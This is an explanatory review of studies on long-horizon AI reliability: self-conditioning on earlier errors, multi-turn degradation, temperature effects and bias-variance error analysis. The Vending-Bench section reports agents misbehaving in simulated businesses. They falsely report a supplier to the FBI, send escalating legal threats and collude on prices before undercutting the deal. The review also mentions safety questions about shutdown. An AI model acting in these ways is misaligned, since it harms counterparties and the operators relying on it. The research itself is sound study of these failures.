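Larger models lost less accuracy as runs grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Wrong replies in the history still reduced their accuracy, so greater size had not solved self-conditioning.

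Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks, where people can disagree about whether a step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that another team had annotated, and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. One WebShop agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because the categories include overlong plans and misjudged progress. We also can't tell from them whether the early mistakes caused the later ones, because there is no comparison to successful runs.

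### Thinking mode and longer tasks in one turn

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models toward producing correct answers rather than likely continuations, and the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened those turns' influence. They also report that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which is puzzling because each total in the task builds on the last. The explanation therefore remains tentative.

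Writing out their reasoning was not enough to stop Gemma 3 models from becoming less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. These models had no thinking mode but were prompted to reason step by step.

Reasoning also increases how much a model can do in a single reply. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. The table shows the results for four models with reasoning. The last column gives the per-word error rate that would produce an 80% success rate at that length if every word carried the same risk.

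| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

The team ran only 20 to 50 attempts per test on these models, so the exact lengths are uncertain, but that uncertainty can't explain a fivefold gap between the top two models. The task is also easier than one where each step depends on the last, because a list of numbers can be added in any order. But the benefit of reasoning was similar when the models had to multiply a chain of small matrices.

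These models are from 2025, and newer studies have used more demanding tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried out MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would almost certainly have produced a wrong fingerprint. The result shows what a model can do with a lot of support, because the setup kept the intermediate state explicit and repeated individual calculations to check that they agreed.

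*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments and tests much newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. Of the runs that reached a given segment, typically 88% passed it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% with GLM-5.3-Flash. Compounded over six segments, these rates give overall success rates of 47% and 16%.

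The agreement with $p^t$ is not evidence of a constant error rate, though. The 88% is the geometric mean of six pass rates, so raising it to the sixth power gives their product whether the rates rise, fall or stay level.

### Other evidence that errors breed errors

Newer experiments have found similar effects outside the running-sum task. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports an experiment that changed how many of a model's own earlier answers in a long text were correct. More early errors led to more errors later. Length also did some harm when the share of correct answers stayed fixed, but the study concludes that it was not the main cause of cascading failures.

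In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts in the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts contained mistakes structured like the old ones. The effect persisted even when models correctly recognized that an earlier attempt had failed. This makes the result for Qwen3's thinking mode look less general. A failed solution to the same problem may be harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn, because it contains ideas that a model might reuse.

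In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models processed items one at a time while keeping a counter that they wrote down and read back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the context caused far more errors in the counter than in the processing of the current item. A model can therefore lose its place in a task while still handling each item well. The tests of lookup and addition point to the same weakness.

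In Khanal and colleagues' agent runs, DeepSeek V3's rate of early failure rose from 2% on the shortest tasks to 11% on the longest. They see this as another sign of linked errors, but a failure near the start of a run can't result from errors that built up over a long one. The increase suggests instead that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning, a possibility that also complicates Zhao's test for rising hazards in METR's data.

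### Does a lower temperature help?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-sum experiment with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and found the same trends as in their main runs, which used a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. The change in temperature was moderate, but if long runs failed mainly because of unlucky draws, greedy decoding should have prevented many of the failures. The result makes sense if earlier errors change the model's probabilities, because greedy decoding always chooses a wrong total once it is the most likely reply.

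*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It splits complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several turns of a conversation. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

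Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average in these conversations than with the complete instruction. When they got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

The team simulated each conversation ten times at temperature 1. They call a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On pass-or-fail tasks, an instruction's unreliability is near 100 if at least two of the ten runs pass and at least two fail, and near 0 otherwise. Average unreliability on these tasks is therefore roughly the percentage of instructions with mixed results.

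Laban and colleagues then varied the temperature for two OpenAI models. The table gives their unreliability.

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| As a list, in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| In conversation, user at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
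| In conversation, user at temperature 0.5 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 31.8 |
| In conversation, user at temperature 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

With a single message, temperature 0 cut unreliability by more than half. In conversation, it reduced GPT-4o's unreliability by about a fifth and had no consistent effect on GPT-4o-mini. About 30 points of unreliability remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0, so the setting did not make conversations reliable. Laban and colleagues explain that one different token in an early turn can change everything that follows, and servers produce such differences even under greedy decoding. The simulated user adds further variation because it rephrases each piece of the instruction and chooses which to reveal next. Given this added variation and the age of both models, the test doesn't show how much temperature matters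 for current agents.

When the team split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, both models were already much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference, so the decline in conversation did not build up gradually over many turns. Committing to an answer too early seems to matter more than the number of pieces. On code and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Easier conversations may also have encouraged models to wait, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that answering early caused the lower scores.

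In a further test, the simulated user ended some conversations by repeating every piece of the instruction in one final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in these conversations, compared with 90.9 when it received the pieces as a list with no earlier conversation. The last message contained all the necessary information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. The most likely reason is the models' own premature answers, since their later solutions grew longer and often kept earlier assumptions that the user's new information should have replaced. The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Thinking mode therefore did not generally protect against earlier mistakes, although it succeeded on the running sum.

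### Losing the thread of a simulated business

Open-ended work gives an agent more ways to go wrong than a running sum does. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. An agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. Its context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, though the agent could save notes and look them up later.

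Each model had five runs. The table shows the average and lowest final net worth for five of the models, the average day sales stopped, and the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up.

| Model | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Sales stopped | Memory full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | day 86 | day 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | day 35 | day 33 |
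| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | day 8 | day 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | day 65 | day 50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned, on average, well above the $844 that a person earned in a single five-hour attempt, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked stock and daily sales systematically and found that sales rose at weekends.

The failures often began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person could have checked again later. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Although its goods had arrived, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After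 a similar delivery mix-up, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which did nothing, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

These are cases of lost thread, since most of the messages were readable and many followed sensibly from a false premise. They look like self-conditioning, because each message added more text that treated the premise as true. But the transcripts can't confirm that, since nobody reran the same situations without the mistaken messages. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after writing that its business had failed and producing hundreds of useless messages. It then responded to the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

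Backlund and Petersson also considered whether the agents failed because their context had filled up, by comparing the day the memory became full with the day sales stopped. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled.

That correlation is weak evidence. With nine data points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, and each point averages five very different runs. Other results are more informative. Every model could accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the 30,000 it received. GPT-4o mini's performance also declined over the run when its memory held only 10,000 tokens. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, so the amount of text may still have played some part. A larger memory also holds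 more of the agent's past mistakes, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

Andon Labs has since released a harder version of its benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents now run the business for a simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, puts a run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with a context limit of 69,000 tokens. The main score is the average bank balance after five runs, which doesn't show how much the runs differ. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, far more than the best models do. But an agent could stay coherent throughout a run and still end with a low balance because it priced or negotiated poorly. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a related benchmark, also notes that final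 outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, gives each of several agents its own vending machine. In a test reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of its proposal, or it may equally have meant to undercut them, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. According to an account of a talk by Petersson from AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs began to look at the agents' methods as well as their profits after testing Claude Opus 4.6.

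## How can errors be divided into a consistent and an inconsistent part?

A single failed run can't show whether the model would fail the same way again, so Hägele and colleagues run one fixed model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is the spread of single runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error.

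### From retraining to repeated runs

Statisticians usually apply this division to a training method. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured it for image classifiers in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They randomly divided 50,000 training images in half three times and trained a separate copy of the network on each half, which gave six copies. Variance was the disagreement between copies about the same test image, which measured how much the network's answers depended on which images it was trained on.

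Hägele and colleagues run one fixed model repeatedly instead of retraining it, which changes what counts as bias. If an accident of training makes a model give a wrong date, most retrained copies would still give the right one, so the classical method would count the error mainly as variance. Hägele and colleagues would count it as bias, because every run of the fixed model repeats it.

The classical formula has a third term for noise in the targets. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which assumes that every answer key is correct. If a key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer in every run appears to have a large bias.

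### A worked example

The Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, gives the simplest version. Write the correct answer $y$ as a list with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and write each run's answer $f$ the same way. If $\hat f$ is the average of $f$ over all runs, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\hat f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\hat f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

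where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over runs. The two parts add up exactly because the deviations $f-\hat f$ average to zero.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. A model answers B in 90% of runs and A in 10%, so its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). The squared bias is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. The squared distance from the average is 0.02 for a run that answers B and 1.62 for a run that answers A, so the variance is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1.62 = 0.18$. The table compares this model with two others.

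| Answers over many runs | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 90%, A 10% | 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 10%, B, C and D 30% each | 10% | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

At 10% accuracy, the measure is low for the model that keeps making the same mistake and higher for the model whose mistakes are scattered, as the name suggests.

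The model that is right in 90% of runs has a far higher error-incoherence score than either of the others, although it is just as consistent as the model that answers B in 90% of runs and has the same variance. Their scores differ because the first model's most common answer is right, which leaves it with almost no bias. Error-incoherence therefore depends on accuracy as well as consistency.

Error-incoherence depends strongly on accuracy. If a model is right with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the sum of the two, is then $p$, the same as the accuracy. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, it is $(1+2p)/3$. Every other pattern of wrong answers gives a value between these two. A model with 90% accuracy on a question therefore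 has an error-incoherence between 90% and 93%. A model that is never right and picks one of the three wrong options at random has an error-incoherence of only 33%.

Hägele and colleagues write in a summary of their work that the ratio "disentangles error type and error rate". The ratio does remove the overall scale, since halving both parts leaves it unchanged. But when each run gives a single answer, the ratio still depends on the error rate, because the two parts shrink by different factors. If accuracy rises from 90% to 99% with one wrong alternative, the squared bias falls by a factor of 100 and the variance by a factor of about 9.

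For a set of questions, the measure adds up the variances and the errors before dividing:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Questions that the model always gets right add nothing to either sum. Over a set of questions, the measure can differ between models with the same average accuracy. The three imaginary agents, for example, each succeeded in 60% of their attempts at ten tasks. If success and failure are treated as two possible answers, the agent that always solved six tasks and never solved the other four would score 0, the one with a 60% chance on every task would score 60%, and the mixed one would score 45%. Comparisons between models are therefore easiest to interpret when their accuracy is similar, and a score that rises as a model improves may be rising only because of the improvement.

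### The version behind the main results

For multiple-choice questions, the main results of Hägele and colleagues replace squared error with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a run gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 means an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 an error of 4.6. The split becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_c y_c \ln f_c\Big] = D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

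where $c$ runs over the options. $D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_c a_c \ln(a_c/b_c)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution $b$ is from $a$. The term with $y$ is the bias and the other is the variance. Hägele and colleagues print the cross-entropy without its minus sign, as Yang and colleagues did before them. The sign has to be there, because otherwise the left side would be negative while neither term on the right can be.

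The average $\bar f$ is not the ordinary mean. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves that an exact split of this kind needs the average that lies closest to the runs by the error measure in use. For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence it is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

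$$\bar f_c = \frac{e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln f_c]}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_c e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln f_c]}$$

If A is correct, taking logarithms gives $-\mathbb{E}[\ln f_A] = -\ln \bar f_A - \ln Z$. The term $-\ln \bar f_A$ is the bias, and $-\ln Z$ is the variance, which equals the average divergence of the runs from $\bar f$. The geometric mean gives more weight to confident runs than an ordinary mean does. For example, if two runs on a two-option question give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the ordinary mean is 0.745 and the normalized geometric mean is about 0.91.

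Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, Hägele and colleagues add $10^{-12}$ to every probability before rescaling. This small number has a large effect when a run's answer is a single letter. A run that picks the wrong letter gives the correct one a probability of about $10^{-12}$, which means an error of 27.6, while a run that picks the right letter has almost no error. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, work out what follows for single-letter answers:

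$$\text{bias} \approx 27.6\,(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{correct}}), \qquad \text{variance} \approx 27.6\,(1 - p_{\text{top}})$$

Here $p_{\text{top}}$ is the share of runs that give the most common answer, and $p_{\text{correct}}$ the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, the bias all but disappears. Error-incoherence is then close to 100%, whether the model is right in 60% of runs or in 99%. The three models from the worked example get these scores:

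| Answers over many runs | Brier version | Kullback-Leibler version |
|---|---|---|
| B 90%, A 10% | 10% | 11% |
| A 10%, B, C and D 30% each | 40% | 73% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 90% | 100% |

For most of the commercial models' multiple-choice results, however, the prompt asked the models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) to state a probability for every option rather than pick a single letter, which let them express uncertainty. Variance then measures how much the stated probabilities change from run to run. A model that states 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in every run has no variance, so its whole error counts as bias. If it instead picked one letter per run with those probabilities, its Brier error-incoherence would be 66%. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both answer formats and both error measures. That supports the direction of their findings, but the percentages aren't comparable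 across formats or measures.

Hägele and colleagues also looked at the simplest measure, which scores each run as right or wrong. The bias on a question is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variance is the share of runs that give a different answer from the most common one. When the most common answer is wrong, a different answer can be correct, so variance can reduce the error. The model that gives the wrong answer B in 90% of runs has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and its error rate is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Because variance adds to the error on some questions and reduces it on others, they do not compute error-incoherence for this measure. According to Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, a clean split into bias and variance is a special property of Bregman divergences, the family that includes squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

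### Code and free text

On SWE-bench Verified, unit tests take the place of answer options. Each run gives a list with a 1 for every test that passes and a 0 for every test that fails, and the target is a list of 1s. If $\bar y_j$ is the share of runs that pass test $j$, a task with $T$ tests has

$$\text{bias}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(1-\bar y_j)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\bar y_j(1-\bar y_j)$$

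Suppose an agent always passes the first two of four tests, passes the third in half of its runs and always fails the fourth. The squared bias is 0.3125, the variance is 0.0625, and error-incoherence is 17%. With a single test, error-incoherence again equals the pass rate.

Dividing by $T$ makes the same failure count for less on tasks with more tests. An agent that never repairs the one broken test has an error of 0.5 if the task has two tests and 0.01 if it has a hundred. Unfinished runs also affect the split. A run that reaches the limit of 250 messages or one hour is scored as if the agent had changed nothing, so a task on which every run times out has no variance.

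The safety questions from Model-Written Evals, which cover topics such as survival and being shut down, come in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the target is the answer labeled as aligned, and bias is a consistent tendency to choose a different one. The open-ended form has no correct text to compare with. Hägele and colleagues pass each final answer, without the reasoning, to an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They average the squared distances of the 30 embeddings from their mean. This gives a variance but no bias, so error-incoherence cannot be calculated.

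Embedding variance is better evidence that answers differ than that they contradict each other, because embeddings also capture differences unrelated to contradiction, such as a change of emphasis or style. An experiment by Graham and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. For each question, an AI judge grouped 20 answers from the same model by whether one speaker could sincerely hold them all, and found 1.5 groups on average. Clustering the same answers by embedding distance gave 6.3 groups, though the exact number depends on the distance threshold and on the embedding model, which was smaller than the one Hägele and colleagues used.

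### Where the variation comes from

On the safety questions, all 30 runs use the same prompt and differ only through sampling. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), each prompt begins with a few example questions and answers. Hägele and colleagues drew ten different sets of examples and sampled three answers with each, so the variance on these benchmarks combines the effect of sampling with the effect of irrelevant changes to the prompt.

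For squared error, the total variance is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance between the prompts' average answers. Suppose five of ten prompts always lead a model to the correct answer A, and the other five always lead it to B. Someone who tests only one prompt will see either no errors or the same error every time. Testing all ten gives an error-incoherence of 50%. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) proves the general rule that holding a source of randomness fixed makes the bias look larger and the variance smaller than they are in total. Scores from GPQA and the safety questions therefore measure somewhat different things.

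Sampling settings matter for the same reason, since perfectly repeatable greedy decoding on a fixed prompt would make every error count as bias. The Qwen3 models ran at their recommended settings for thinking mode, so their scores apply only to those settings. In another experiment, small models imitate an optimization algorithm under greedy decoding, and the variance comes from their different starting points.

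Thirty runs per question are enough for stable overall averages, but not always for single questions. Hägele and colleagues took 100 answers per question from o3-mini on GPQA and recalculated the averages from smaller samples. The averages settled at around 30 answers per question. With a finite sample, a little of the variance also ends up in the bias, because the average is calculated from the same runs. With 30 independent runs and squared error, the variance comes out about 3% too low. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing by one less than the number of runs, but they found no such correction for cross-entropy. The correction assumes independent runs, and three answers to the same prompt all depend on the choice of prompt.

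Even a perfect estimate would not explain why the answers vary. Graham and colleagues point to two causes that they distinguish from incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it differently on different runs, or the model may have to choose between options when it has no preference. They cite a finding that GPT-4o picked a neutral option every time when researchers added one to forced choices between nations.

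To reduce both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions about high-stakes or clear-cut matters, such as whether it's fine to drive after four beers, and let the models answer freely. A model that calls a question unclear in every run counts as consistent. Across 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the answers amounted to the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question on average. The result shows that the amount of disagreement between runs depends heavily on what the questions ask and on which differences between answers count. It doesn't establish that these models are coherent in general, since Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a sensible model's answers should not vary.

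## Do failures become less consistent as reasoning and action sequences lengthen?

Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors vary more from run to run on questions where it reasons longer and on tasks where it takes more actions. They call this "our most robust finding", and the correlation appears in almost everything they measured. It is much less clear whether length causes the inconsistency, because models also tend to reason longest about the questions they find hardest.

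### Longer reasoning goes with more varied errors

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Between them, the models answered the science questions in GPQA, 5,700 questions from MMLU and the safety questions, and tried to fix the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each model, the team sorted the questions by average reasoning length, or the SWE-bench issues by number of actions, then divided them into groups of equal size and calculated error-incoherence for each group.

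Error-incoherence rose with length in all these settings. The results appear as curves with a written description, but without a table of percentages. On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, and variance grew faster. The slope differed between model families but was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of different sizes, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

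On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short action sequences and the steepest rise as sequences lengthened, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. Part of o3-mini's rise may reflect greater effort on the issues where it took more actions, since it scored better on those issues, unlike the other models. An agent that gives up early fails the same tests in every run, while one that keeps working sometimes repairs the code and sometimes breaks it.

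The evidence is weakest for the safety questions. In the multiple-choice form, the team left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend, so we can't tell from the remaining sets how general the trend is. The team shows every set for the open-ended form, and the answers' embeddings mostly spread out more as reasoning gets longer, though some of that spread may reflect only differences in wording. Claude Sonnet 4's constantly changing answer about disconnection is an extreme case, which the team chose because its variance was among the highest in the data.

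### Harder questions also take longer

Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. Difficulty alone could make answers vary. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models each wrote 40 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. For every model, the number of different answers rose with the problem's difficulty level.

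Uncertainty may make responses both longer and less consistent. *PEAR* (2025) reports that, in all the model families and mathematics benchmarks it examined, reasoning models write longer responses when their token probabilities are more spread out. A model that is uncertain between two answers may reason for longer and also give different answers in different runs, without the extra reasoning causing the disagreement.

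One reader, commenting on RobertM's 2026 critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called the length result trivial. The reader argued that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that mistakes are variance, so the share of variance has to rise. But a model can also repeat the same mistake in every run, so the result could have gone the other way.

Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer runs of the same questions, so that the longer runs wouldn't come from harder questions. They split each question's runs at its median reasoning length on GPQA, or its median number of actions on SWE-bench, and calculated error-incoherence separately for the two halves. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer halves on both benchmarks, while average accuracy differed little.

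However, similar average accuracy can hide a larger drop on the few questions where runs disagree, and those questions supply almost all the variance. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares responses to the same question and finds that length barely affects accuracy on easy and very hard questions. On questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks at or slightly below the average length of the correct responses and is lower for shorter and longer responses.

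In a hypothetical set of ten questions, a model always gets the same six right and the same two wrong, and its accuracy on the other two depends on how long it reasons. Whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

| | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the two variable questions | 90% | 70% |
| Average accuracy on all ten | 78% | 74% |
| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 8% | 16% |

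In the longer runs, error-incoherence doubles while average accuracy falls by only 4 points. These runs are less consistent, but they are also less accurate on the two questions that matter. A fairer comparison would report accuracy in both the shorter and longer halves for the questions with mixed results.

### Three explanations for the longer runs

Long reasoning might itself make a model less consistent, because runs can diverge at each additional step. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates along a sequence unless something corrects it.

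The questions could produce the same pattern, because a long argument can justify more answers than a short one. Suppose a standard formula leads to answer B in three lines, while A, C and D look plausible only after someone considers corrections to it. Short runs will mostly end at B, and long runs could end at any of the four. This would happen with any competent reasoner, so it would not show that a model becomes unstable as it reasons for longer. Splitting each question's runs at the median length doesn't rule this out, because longer chains can still support more answers to the same question.

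A chance event early in a run could also affect both its length and its answer. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values tilt their numerical estimates, found that longer reasoning went with less tilt in most of the models. For Claude Opus 4.7, this held within eight of nine questions, so differences between the questions couldn't explain it. But a first estimate on the undesirable side of a threshold seemed to lead to both longer reasoning and less tilt, which would produce the correlation even if the extra reasoning did nothing to reduce the tilt. Similarly, a run that starts with a doubtful assumption might take longer and be more likely to reach an unusual answer.

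Deliberately lengthening the reasoning avoids some of these problems, but the results conflict. Larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence for most of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested. But they cite an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which outputs became more variable when the word "Wait" was inserted to prolong reasoning. Forced continuation may not resemble a model's own reasoning, and a larger budget may give the model more opportunity to find errors. Hägele and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning, as a rough sign of backtracking. This ratio rose with error-incoherence on MMLU but had no clear relation to it on GPQA.

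A better experiment would interrupt the same runs at fixed points, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and ask for an answer each time. If runs that later become long already disagree at 1,000 tokens, their length reflects uncertainty that was already there. If they agree at first and disagree later, the added reasoning is at least part of the cause. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests why total length is a poor guide. A small DeepSeek-R1 model gave the same answer in all three samples on 93% of logic problems, apparently because it had settled on an answer well before it stopped writing.

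Interrupting runs would not rule out the possibility that long arguments support more answers. To test this, researchers would need tasks in which the number of steps changes but the plausible answers stay the same, such as determining whether a running total is odd or even after 10, 100 or 1,000 additions. If errors still became less consistent as the number of additions grew, a wider range of justifiable answers could not be the reason.

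### Small models that imitate an optimizer

One of the team's own experiments does control the number of steps. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is a position described by four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point, and the matrix $A$ sets the curvature. The curvature is 50 times greater in one direction than in another, so the function resembles a long, narrow valley that is difficult to descend efficiently. Each step of the hand-coded program moves a distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. The program generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps, and the team used 90% of them for training.

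A transformer reads the current position as a string of digits and signs and writes the next step in the same form. During the test, software adds that step to the position and gives the transformer only the result, not its earlier steps. A mistake therefore affects later steps only by changing the position. The team started each transformer from 4,096 different points, let it take 2,048 steps under greedy decoding, and compared its positions with the true minimum.

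Error-incoherence rose as the transformers took more steps. Smaller ones eventually stopped following the correct path and got stuck, which limited their variance, so their error-incoherence levelled off at a lower value. Larger ones followed the path for longer. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences reliably.

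The experiment avoids the problem of longer questions being harder, but it varies the starting point instead of repeating runs from the same one. Its variance therefore shows that a transformer's success depends on where it starts. The 30 runs per question measure how often a language model gives different answers to the same question.

A variance-dominated error can also be a sign of success here. The hand-coded program always moves by 0.005, so it generally can't stop exactly at the minimum and keeps stepping around it. A transformer that copied the program perfectly would do the same. Its final positions would probably lie on all sides of the minimum, so their average would be very close to it and nearly all of the tiny remaining error would be variance.

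RobertM objects that the smaller transformers' large bias comes from a lack of ability and doesn't mean they were pursuing a different objective. David Johnston, who defends the study in the comments, replies that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, though he leaves open how strong that evidence is. We can't learn much from the experiment about models learning a wrong target, because every transformer was trained only on correct examples of a single objective.

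### Larger models on easy and hard questions

For language models, the effect of size on the consistency of errors depends on how hard the questions are. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

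The team fitted separate power laws to bias and variance. If squared bias falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ as the number of parameters $N$ grows, and variance falls in proportion to $N^{-\beta}$, then

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2} \propto N^{\,\alpha-\beta}$$

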